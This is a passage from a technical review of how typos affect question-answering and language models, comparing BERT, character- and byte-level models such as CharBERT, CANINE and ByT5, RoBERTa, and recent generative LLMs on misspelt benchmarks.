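CharBERT scored highest on both sets of questions. Ma and colleagues also say its score dropped the least, but the word recogniser's dropped less, here and on the two other tasks they tested. On clean text, the recogniser scored 12.8 points below BERT because it changed words that were already correct. It processed all the inputs, so it may have altered answers in the passages as well.

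The scores on misspelt questions look worse when compared with a system that always abstains, which gets an F1 of 50.1 on the development questions of SQuAD 2.0. BERT gets exactly the same score on the misspelt questions. It may have abstained on nearly all of them, which would make sense because a misspelt name resembles a name that the passage never mentions. A mixture of right and wrong answers could also produce the same average. BERT kept none of the part of its clean score above 50.1, while CharBERT kept 22% and BERT with the recogniser kept 38%.

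The noise may have been very heavy. Ma and colleagues report that they changed 23% of the words in SQuAD 2.0, about the same rate as NoiseQA's keyboard program, which lowered BERT's score by only 11.0 points. But their rule changed 52% of the words in QNLI, and the share of words changed in the SQuAD questions may have been closer to 52%.

### How much the characters contribute

CharBERT differs from BERT both in its input and in its training on misspelt words. Ma and colleagues separated the two on a misspelt version of QNLI. Accuracy was as follows:

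| Input | Without training on typos | With training on typos |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces only | 63.4% | 75.8% |
| Pieces and characters | 68.3% | 80.1% |

Training on typos added about 12 points with either kind of input, while the character channel added 4 to 5. Three of the four kinds of error in the test also appeared in the training data, which favours the models trained on typos. On SQuAD 2.0, however, training on typos raised BERT's score by only 2.3 points, and CharBERT scored another 3.9 points higher. About half of that 3.9-point lead also appeared on clean questions.

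CharBERT does not seem to work by moving the vector of a misspelt word back to that of the correct word. Ma and colleagues compared the final vectors of words in news text before and after adding typos, using the average of

(1 − cosine similarity) / 2

which is 0 if the typos change nothing. It was 0.061 for BERT, 0.041 for the typo-trained BERT and 0.099 for CharBERT. The most accurate model thus had the vectors that moved furthest. They suggest that CharBERT learned to represent misspelt words in a different way, because its training required it to name the original word from them. If so, a low similarity between the vectors of a misspelt word and its correct form does not prove that the model has failed to recognise the word.

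### One vector for each word

CharacterBERT, which is a different model from CharBERT, drops WordPiece. El Boukkouri and colleagues replaced the table of piece vectors with a module from ELMo that computes a vector for each whole word from its characters. The module represents each character as 16 numbers and runs filters over every sequence of one to seven characters. It keeps each filter's highest output across the word, and further layers turn these outputs into a vector of the size BERT uses.

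Many filters should respond to "inspird" and "inspire" in the same way because both contain "inspir". A misspelt word also remains a single token, so an ordinary typo no longer lengthens the question or shifts the passage.

El Boukkouri and colleagues compared CharacterBERT with BERT on misspelt text from MedNLI, a medical natural language inference dataset. When they misspelt 40% of the words in the test set only, CharacterBERT was about 5 points ahead, compared with less than 1 point on clean text. It still did better than BERT when the training text also contained errors. Models choose one of three labels in MedNLI, so the result does not show how well CharacterBERT would find the start and end of an answer.

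There is closer evidence from passage retrieval. Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, trained dense retrievers based on both models and tested them on MS MARCO. The table gives MRR@10:

| Training | BERT, clean | BERT, misspelt | CharacterBERT, clean | CharacterBERT, misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.321 | 0.162 |
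| Clean and misspelt queries | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.326 | 0.258 |
| Dual self-teaching | 0.336 | 0.260 | 0.332 | 0.288 |

Dual self-teaching trains the retriever to score passages the same way for a misspelt query as for the correct one, and to score both versions of the query alike for each passage. Replacing BERT with CharacterBERT raised the score on misspelt queries by only 0.019 when neither model was trained on typos, while adding misspelt queries to BERT's training raised it by 0.084.

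The pattern is even clearer on the 60 misspelt queries from AOL's search logs. CharacterBERT scored slightly below BERT after training on clean queries (0.268 against 0.276 in nDCG@10), but well above it after dual self-teaching (0.529 against 0.432). Access to the letters seems to help mainly when the model is also trained on typos.

CharacterBERT took 55 hours to pre-train, compared with 26.5 for BERT on the same hardware, mainly because it has to predict whole words from a list of 100,000 and, unlike BERT, cannot reuse its input vectors to do so. Fine-tuning took 19% longer on average, but the finished model was slightly faster than BERT.

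### Character input in older readers

If access to letters were enough, some readers older than BERT should withstand typos well. BiDAF combines a vector for each whole word with one computed from its letters, and ELMo's vectors come entirely from letters. Ravichander and colleagues tested both on the NoiseQA questions, with these F1 scores:

| Reader | Clean | Corrupted by the program | Retyped by people |
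|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 75.4 | 63.8 | 73.3 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 73.6 | 81.8 |

BiDAF lost slightly more performance than BERT on both kinds of typos, and BiDAF with ELMo lost about as much as BERT. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that character-level input alone does not guarantee robustness.

BiDAF and BERT differ in more than their use of characters, so the comparison does not prove that character information is useless. BiDAF relies partly on whole-word vectors, which help little with misspelt words, and it lacks BERT's extensive pre-training. Adding ELMo, which brings both more character information and more pre-training, reduced the losses.

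The same difficulty affects the experiment with look-alike letters, in which BERT made far fewer errors than a reader built on ELMo. An earlier version of that study, *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2020), warns that the two models are not directly comparable. It also reports that BERT was less confident than the ELMo reader when it was wrong, which would make BERT's errors easier to catch.

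### Models without word pieces

The simplest way to remove the tokenizer is to treat every character as a token. *CANINE* (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) tests this with a multilingual version of BERT. Training became about ten times slower, because the input was four times as long and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. F1 for finding the answer also fell, from 51.3 to 43.7, on TyDi QA, a set of questions in 11 languages that people wrote before anyone looked for the answers.

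CANINE shortens the input before the layers that require the most computation. The first layer applies attention only within blocks of 128 characters, and a convolution then reduces every four positions to one. Twelve ordinary transformer layers process the shortened sequence. The model then expands the result to one vector per character, so an answer can start and end at any character. This version scored 53.0 on TyDi QA and trained at about two thirds of multilingual BERT's speed. Adding vectors for short sequences of characters raised the score to 57.0.

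An example in Kiswahili suggests why characters may help. The question "Who owns Chelsea?" contains "milikiwa", while the passage has the related form "ikimilikiwa". Multilingual BERT splits the first into "milik" and "iwa" and the second into "iki", "mi", "iki" and "wa", so the two words share no pieces. CANINE found the right passage. A typo breaks the match between question and passage in much the same way, but the TyDi QA scores are for clean text, so they do not measure robustness to typos.

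Reading characters is also a disadvantage when recognising names. On news text, CANINE without the extra sequence vectors had an F1 of 74.0, compared with 87.8 for multilingual BERT. It missed "JCPenney", for example, which BERT seemed to have memorised. Adding the vectors raised CANINE's F1 to 86.7.

Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021), in *ByT5*, did test question answering with noise. ByT5 receives text as bytes, which for English means one per letter, and writes its answer byte by byte instead of selecting a span. They compared it with mT5, a model of the same size that uses word pieces, on a simpler version of TyDi QA that supplies the right passage. The noise was in the questions and passages, in training as well as testing. The clean F1 was 85.3 for mT5 and 87.7 for ByT5, and the table shows how many points each lost:

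| Noise | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters deleted | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| 20% of characters repeated one to three times | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Capitals with spaces between them ("A N  O W L") | 27.7 | 4.8 |
| All capitals | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Random capitals | 14.3 | 0.2 |

ByT5 lost less performance under every kind of noise, but its advantage was smallest for deletions, which are the closest to ordinary typos. Deletions remove information that no input representation can restore, whereas the other kinds of noise keep every letter in place and mainly disrupt tokenization. Random capitals would not affect the uncased version of BERT.

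The reference answers stayed clean when noise was added to the passages, so the models had to find each answer and correct its spelling. Xue and colleagues therefore did not test question answering with noise that was absent from training, because they considered it unreasonable to expect a model that had only learned to copy answers to start correcting them.

In a test on natural language inference, deletions lowered mT5's score by 18.3 points and ByT5's by 11.4. *MANTa* (2022) found less benefit from reading bytes when it compared T5, which uses word pieces, with ByT5 and its own byte-based model. The three performed similarly when only the test data contained noise, and the two byte-based models did better only after training on noise.

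### The price of longer input

ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5 at classifying pairs of sentences, and 3.7 to 6.4 times slower at summarising documents. On clean text from two collections of English language tasks, ByT5 did better than mT5 at the two smallest model sizes and trailed by at most 1.5 points at the larger ones.

Later work has reduced the computation that byte-level models need. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, group bytes into patches that are longer where the next byte is easy to predict, so the model spends less computation on predictable text. Their models, with up to 8 billion parameters, matched models that use word pieces and were reportedly more robust. Smith, Ponti and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, convert existing models to bytes instead of training from scratch, with results close to those of the originals. *One Byte,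 One Token* (2026) converts a model with 27 billion parameters without grouping bytes. The new model kept most of the original's ability and handled individual characters better, but it was slower.

Recent tests with misspelt text mostly favour byte-level models. *TokSuite* (2025), which measures how the choice of tokenizer affects language models, reports a drop of only 0.04 for a byte-level model on English spelling errors and 0.18 on noise in several languages, including typos and OCR errors. However, the model needed more tokens per word than any other tested. TokenMonster, which still splits text into pieces but does not use WordPiece's greedy method, also held up well across languages, so a better way of splitting words might bring some of the benefit without the longer input.

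*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) offers much weaker evidence. It tested models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best of four continuations of a text. Its byte-level model averaged 29.0% on clean and altered versions of the test, and an ordinary transformer averaged 27.7%. Guessing would get 25%, so neither model's accuracy could fall much before reaching chance. HellaSwag also does not require finding an answer in a passage.

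### One code for a word and its typos

In RobEn, the method of Jones and colleagues, the most common word in each group of similarly spelt words serves as a shared code for the whole group and its typos, so BERT gets less information about spelling. Jones and colleagues wanted the typos of a word to produce few different codes, which they call stability, and different words to keep different codes, which they call fidelity. Their program looks for the grouping with the highest value of

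γ·Fid + (1 − γ)·Stab, with Stab = −Σ ρ(w)·|B(w)|

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and |B(w)| is the number of codes that its typos can produce. Fid falls when words share a code, especially when two common words do.

If γ is 0, any two words that share a possible typo get the same code. "At" and "about" then get the same code because each shares a typo with the rare word "abet". A higher γ can give the two common words different codes, but typos of "abet" may then produce more than one code. Jones and colleagues used a γ of 0.3.

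If BERT is right on every sequence of codes that the permitted typos can produce for an example, no combination of those typos can make it wrong. For 66% of the SST-2 sentences and 37% of the QNLI examples, there was only one such sequence, and for most others there were only a few.

The permitted typos are limited to one per word and must leave the first and last letters unchanged. This excludes "yhe" for "the", stray spaces and two errors in one word. BERT with RobEn was guaranteed to classify an average of 71.3% of examples correctly under any permitted typos, across six classification tasks. RobEn lowered BERT's average accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 76.1%.

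Jones and colleagues did not test RobEn with a reader. RobEn keeps the number and order of the words, so a reader could choose positions in the coded passage and a program could copy the original words from those positions. The answer would then be exact text, but BERT might choose the wrong place. In an invented example, the passage is "Jon resigned in 1911. Joan resigned in 1923." The two names differ by one letter, so they might share a code. If they did, the question "When did Joan resign?" would fit both sentences, even without a typo. "Who resigned in 1923?" would avoid this problem, because the year identifies the sentence and the program could copy "Joan" from the original.

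A model that generates its answers, as ByT5 does, would have trouble with both questions. Even if it found the right sentence for the second one, the code would not distinguish "Jon" from "Joan".

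## Whether later models still fail

Several later encoders select answers from a passage as BERT does, but had longer or different pre-training. In most experiments they lose less accuracy to typos than BERT, though they still lose a great deal when typos are frequent. Generative language models, which write their answers, also do worse on misspelt text. Researchers usually test them on other tasks, so they are hard to compare with BERT.

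### Encoders after BERT

RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT appeared in 2019. RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text, much of it from the web. XLNet was trained to predict words in varying orders instead of filling in hidden ones.

In the 2021 tests by Ravichander and colleagues, RoBERTa matched BERT on the clean XQuAD questions but did better on the misspelt ones. It scored an F1 of 77.0 against BERT's 73.6 on questions with keyboard errors added by a program, and 83.4 against 81.8 on questions that people had retyped. On the retyped questions that differed from the original, RoBERTa lost an average of 2.8 points of exact match, compared with 7.0 for BERT.

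Two other experiments put the errors elsewhere. In 2020, Aspillaga and colleagues corrupted the words of SQuAD 1.1 passages and tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In 2021, Bagla and colleagues replaced characters in SQuAD 2.0, in the training data as well as the test data. The table gives the percentage of its clean score that each reader kept, using exact match for the SQuAD 1.1 passages and F1 for the rest:

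| Typos | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD questions, retyped by people | 97 | 99 | – | – |
| XQuAD questions, keyboard program | 87 | 91 | – | – |
| SQuAD 1.1 passages, human misspellings | 58 | 64 | 67 | – |
| SQuAD 1.1 passages, two letters swapped | 41 | 54 | 50 | – |
| SQuAD 1.1 passages, inner letters shuffled | 35 | 38 | 37 | – |
| SQuAD 1.1 passages, one wrong key per word | 28 | 35 | 32 | – |
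| SQuAD 1.1 passages, all letters shuffled | 7 | 4 | 5 | – |
| SQuAD 2.0, 5% of characters replaced | 91 | 94 | – | 90 |
| SQuAD 2.0, 25% of characters replaced | 46 | 58 | – | 50 |

RoBERTa kept more of its accuracy than BERT in every test except the one that shuffled all the letters, where every model did poorly. But its advantage was modest compared with the accuracy both models lost. With a wrong-key typo in every word of the passage, RoBERTa's exact match fell from 85.8 to 30.4 and BERT's from 82.5 to 23.1. With a quarter of the characters replaced in SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa scored an F1 of 48.2 and BERT 33.0. RoBERTa had already led by 10.6 points on clean text in that experiment, so only about a third of its lead on the noisy text came from better resistance to noise.

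The later encoders did not always do better than BERT on other tasks. With a quarter of the characters replaced, RoBERTa scored slightly below BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences (73.3 against 74.6). XLNet's score fell further than BERT's on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task.

Wikipedia edits, most of which are not typos, also harmed older and newer encoders about equally. In 2025 tests by Yulong Wu and colleagues on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa-base lost 2.1% of its F1 and DeBERTa-large, a later relative, lost 2.2%. Both losses were within the range for the four versions of BERT. The researchers acknowledge that neither SQuAD nor these models represent the state of the art, but they used them because the task is simple and the models perform it stably, which makes the effect of an edit easier to isolate.

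### Possible reasons for RoBERTa's advantage

Aspillaga and colleagues found that models with higher scores on clean text were also more robust. But better performance on clean text can't fully explain resistance to typos, because typos lowered RoBERTa's score on XQuAD less than BERT's even though their clean scores were almost identical.

RoBERTa's training text is a more likely reason. Web pages contain more misspellings than books and encyclopedia articles, so RoBERTa had more opportunity to learn what the fragments of a misspelt word stand for. If this were the main reason, RoBERTa's advantage should be greatest for errors that people often make. This was true on XQuAD, where people's typos lowered RoBERTa's F1 by 37% as much as BERT's, and the program's typos lowered it by 68% as much. But in the corrupted passages, RoBERTa's advantage was smaller for human misspellings than for swapped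 letters. The number of errors also differed between kinds of noise, so neither comparison establishes whether the training text is the main reason.

RoBERTa also splits words by a different method, called byte-level subwords. The method starts from single bytes, which for English means single letters, and merges sequences that often occur together. Unlike ByT5, which reads text letter by letter, RoBERTa therefore still turns common words into single pieces, and a typo can break them up. The method guarantees that no word becomes an unknown token, but English typos hardly ever cause that in BERT either.

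XLNet's results are further evidence that byte-level subwords are not essential. XLNet splits words differently, yet it kept more of its score than BERT did under every kind of passage noise except full shuffling, and more than RoBERTa did with human misspellings. XLNet was also trained on web text, so its results fit the explanation based on training data, but its training task differs from BERT's too.

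Separating these causes would require pre-training the same model several times, changing only the text, the length of training or the method of splitting words each time. None of the three experiments did this. Bagla and colleagues list RoBERTa's greater stability as an open question.

### Generative models on reading comprehension

A generative model usually receives the passage and the question in a prompt, with no further training on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models this way, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. One of the tasks was Belebele, a reading comprehension test in which a model chooses among four answers to a question about a short passage.

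The typos came from MulTypo, a program that places them at random but imitates the habits of typists. It is more likely to alter long words and letters later in a word, and it never alters numbers or a word's first letter. It swaps two letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. People judged 10 out of 15 English sentences with MulTypo's typos to be natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 for a simpler program that ignored the keyboard. In Belebele, the typos could appear in the passage, the question and the answer options.

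With one typo for every ten words, the average score of the Qwen models on Belebele fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the models kept about four fifths of their lead over chance. This average covers 12 languages and includes a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, so it does not show how well a strong model reads misspelt English.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on several tasks with keyboard errors added at a rate of 0.1. In its standard mode, the model averaged 90.8% accuracy on clean text. In its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, it was about as accurate on clean text but lost an average of 14.7 points when keyboard errors were added, the largest drop among the leading models tested. The sample size was only 100, so the results for single tasks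 are uncertain by several points.

In the same test, losses were smallest on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper attributes the losses in thinking mode to reasoning, which supposedly amplifies the effect of input errors. Part of the difference between the two tasks must also come from guessing, as with sentiment classification and SQuAD, because BoolQ has only two possible answers.

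Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that natural language inference is fairly robust and that tasks requiring reasoning are fragile. Their results for Gemma 3 4B in English, German, French and Hindi make it possible to correct for guessing. The table shows how much of the score above guessing level at a typo rate of 10% remained at 70%:

| Source of typos | Inference (XNLI) | Reading comprehension (Belebele) | Exam questions (MMMLU) | Mathematics (MGSM) |
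|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Program that ignores the keyboard | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Misspellings from Wikipedia edits | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Inference no longer looks robust. The model kept less of its performance on inference than on mathematics with two of the three kinds of typo, and only slightly more with the third. It kept the most, or practically the most, on reading comprehension with all three, perhaps because a passage, like a long film review, contains enough information to make up for many damaged words. These figures come from one small model and far more typos than people make, so they mainly show that raw losses are a poor basis for ranking tasks.

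The limit on answer length may also have made mathematics look more fragile. Models could write at most 200 tokens for an MGSM problem, including the steps of the solution. If typos led a model to write more, perhaps by first restating the problem, it could hit the limit before reaching the answer.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training data contains similar ones. The Belebele results do not fully support this. At a 10% typo rate, Gemma 3 4B scored 76.6% with MulTypo's errors, 74.8% with the simpler program's errors and 73.1% with real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The Wikipedia collection is an imperfect test, though, because some of its entries replace a word with one of a different meaning.

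### Typos in exam questions

Many recent tests use multiple-choice exams without a passage. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that legal benchmarks should reflect how people without a lawyer write. It introduced typos (deletions, swaps or keyboard slips) into every second, third or fourth word of questions from LEXam, a collection of law exams. The three models tested generally did worse, but by different amounts, and the differences may be large enough to change their ranking. The best model on clean questions might therefore not be the best for someone who types carelessly.

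*LANTERN* (2026) tested mostly small open models and found no uniform pattern. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, accuracy fell steadily as typos became more frequent. On MUSR, which requires reasoning about stories, Phi-4 lost the most, 9.79%, while Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B improved slightly. If a small model's score on the clean questions is already close to chance, typos cannot lower it much, so improvements like these do not prove that the model handles misspelt text well.

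In all of these tests, a program added the typos without checking which ones caused errors. The losses would be larger if the program searched for ones that did, as Gan and colleagues (2024) found when they tested chat models on mathematics problems.

Typos also do more harm when a system has to retrieve the passage, as it did in 2025 experiments by Kepu Zhang and colleagues. Judging by the drop in its overall score, Llama 3 8B lost an average of about 18 F1 points, nearly half its clean score, on questions with errors. Retrieval probably accounts for much of this loss.

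### Size, instructions and examples

Larger models usually keep more of their accuracy when the input has typos. Tsuji and colleagues took word definitions that a model had answered correctly, then added typos to between 1 and 16 tokens. The larger models kept more correct answers but still made errors.

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a typo rate of 10% lowered the average score across all tasks and languages by the following percentages:

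| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

The losses shrink with size in the Gemma and OLMo families but not in Qwen. These percentages may understate the larger models' advantage, because some of a small model's correct answers are lucky guesses, which typos do not reduce.

These figures are for models that had received instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost at least as many points to typos as the untuned ones. For example, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% on mathematics at a typo rate of 40%. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not reduce the losses either, even though the examples contained typos and correct answers. Fine-tuning BERT on typos, by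 contrast, gave it thousands of examples and changed its parameters.

### Typos in other languages

Generative models cope best with typos in English. Zhao and colleagues found that with a typo rate of 10%, the average English score fell by 5.6% for Qwen3 and 3.0% for OLMo 2, and rose by 2.0% for Gemma 3. Qwen3 lost 17.5% in Bengali, while Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 lost 11.9% and 15.8% in Russian. The researchers attribute the differences to the amount of training text and to the script. Russian has plenty of training text, so the amount alone cannot explain the losses there. The averages cover different tasks in different languages, so small differences between them are unreliable.

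Okewunmi, James and Fajemila (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA*, tested three commercial models in Yorùbá, a West African language in which marks on the letters distinguish words. For example, "ogun" means war and "ogún" means twenty. They wrote 50 questions about Yorùbá culture and general knowledge, without passages, and made 48 misspelt versions of each. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating for accuracy, with the percentage of questions that the model declined to answer in brackets:

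| Characters altered | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 (0.7%) | 4.8 (1.0%) | 4.7 (0.4%) |
| 20% | 4.3 (8.4%) | 4.5 (8.0%) | 4.1 (2.5%) |
| 30% | 3.1 (29.4%) | 3.3 (19.7%) | 3.0 (13.4%) |
| 40% | 2.2 (59.1%) | 2.0 (35.0%) | 1.9 (38.1%) |

The models still answered almost perfectly when 10% of characters were changed, which puts an error in about two in five five-letter words. Their ratings fell sharply only at noise levels that would make many words unrecognisable to a person. On English translations of the questions, the ratings stayed high as the noise increased.

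As the noise grew, the models increasingly asked for clarification or said they could not answer. BERT may have reacted similarly to misspelt questions in SQuAD 2.0, where it can abstain. Such replies are more useful than wrong answers, especially if they tell the user that the question was unclear, but the accuracy ratings do not reflect this. The ratings may also favour Gemini, which rated its own answers. The small differences between the models mean little because there were only 50 original questions.

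### Why the scores are hard to compare with BERT's

BERT's answers are spans of the passage, while a chat model may answer in a sentence. Suppose the reference answer is "7 million" and the model writes "The ideal duty was about 7 million". SQuAD's scoring ignores "the", and two of the six remaining words match. The answer is right, but it scores 0 on exact match and 0.5 on F1. Yulong Wu and colleagues therefore judged chat models by inclusion match, which counts an answer as correct if it contains a reference answer.

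Typos can cause errors that lower BERT's exact-match score but that inclusion match doesn't penalize. If a typo changes BERT's answer from "7 million" to "about 7 million", BERT loses an exact match, but a chat model scored by inclusion match loses nothing for the same change. Inclusion match would even accept "either 5 million or 7 million", although the model hasn't chosen between them. Multiple-choice tests such as Belebele avoid these problems, but they also remove the need to find the exact start and end of an answer.

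Typo rates are not comparable either. A 10% rate applies to words in MulTypo but to characters in the Yorùbá experiment, and changing 10% of characters misspells several times as many words. In short questions, rounding can also erase the difference between two rates. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) illustrates rates of 10% and 25% with the question "when does the cannes film festival take place". One version has "plac" and the other "takr", so each has one misspelt word out of eight.

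Memorisation could distort a comparison on SQuAD itself, because the questions, answers and Wikipedia passages have been public since 2016 and a generative model may have seen them in training. A model that remembers the answer does not need to match a misspelt question to the passage, so typos would appear to do little harm. But if the model recognises only the exact wording of the clean question, it has to work out the answer to the misspelt one, and typos could appear to do more harm than they do.

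Generative models can also restate a question without its typos before answering it, which BERT cannot do. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) examined this by giving Qwen3-30B mathematics problems with extra characters inserted by a program. At one noise setting, with thinking mode off, the model began 67.3% of its responses by restating the problem in clean text, though some of these restatements contained errors or left out essential information. At the heaviest levels of ordinary typos, the model could no longer work out the words, so it could not restate the problem.

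A model may not need to write out the correction. According to *Word Form Matters*, Llama models use specialised attention heads to reconstruct scrambled words from their letters. Sperduti and Moreo also cite a study by Moffett and Dhingra (2025) of how well language models recover altered words as evidence that some models, especially commercial ones, are already highly robust to misspellings. However, answering a question takes more than recovering its words, so a model that does this well can still lose accuracy on a longer task.

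Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, use artificially corrupted examples to build a prompt that tells the model to correct the input, then use a second prompt to guide its reasoning. They report significant improvements on arithmetic, commonsense and logic problems. But in Kepu Zhang and colleagues' experiments, telling Llama 3 to correct the question did more harm than the typos did, so the benefit must depend on the prompt, the model or the task.

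Typos hurt GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode more than they hurt the other leading models tested, even though reasoning models might resist typos by restating the question. Part of the reason may be that the model restates the question wrongly, so every later step builds on the wrong problem. Counting how often the model misread the question, and how often it read the question correctly but reasoned badly, would test this explanation.

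To compare a generative model directly with BERT, researchers would give it the clean and misspelt NoiseQA questions with the same passages and require it to copy its answer from the passage, so that F1 would suit both models. Ruling out memorisation would also require newly written passages and questions. None of the tests of generative models described here used both this setup and new material, and none included the strongest models available in late 2026.
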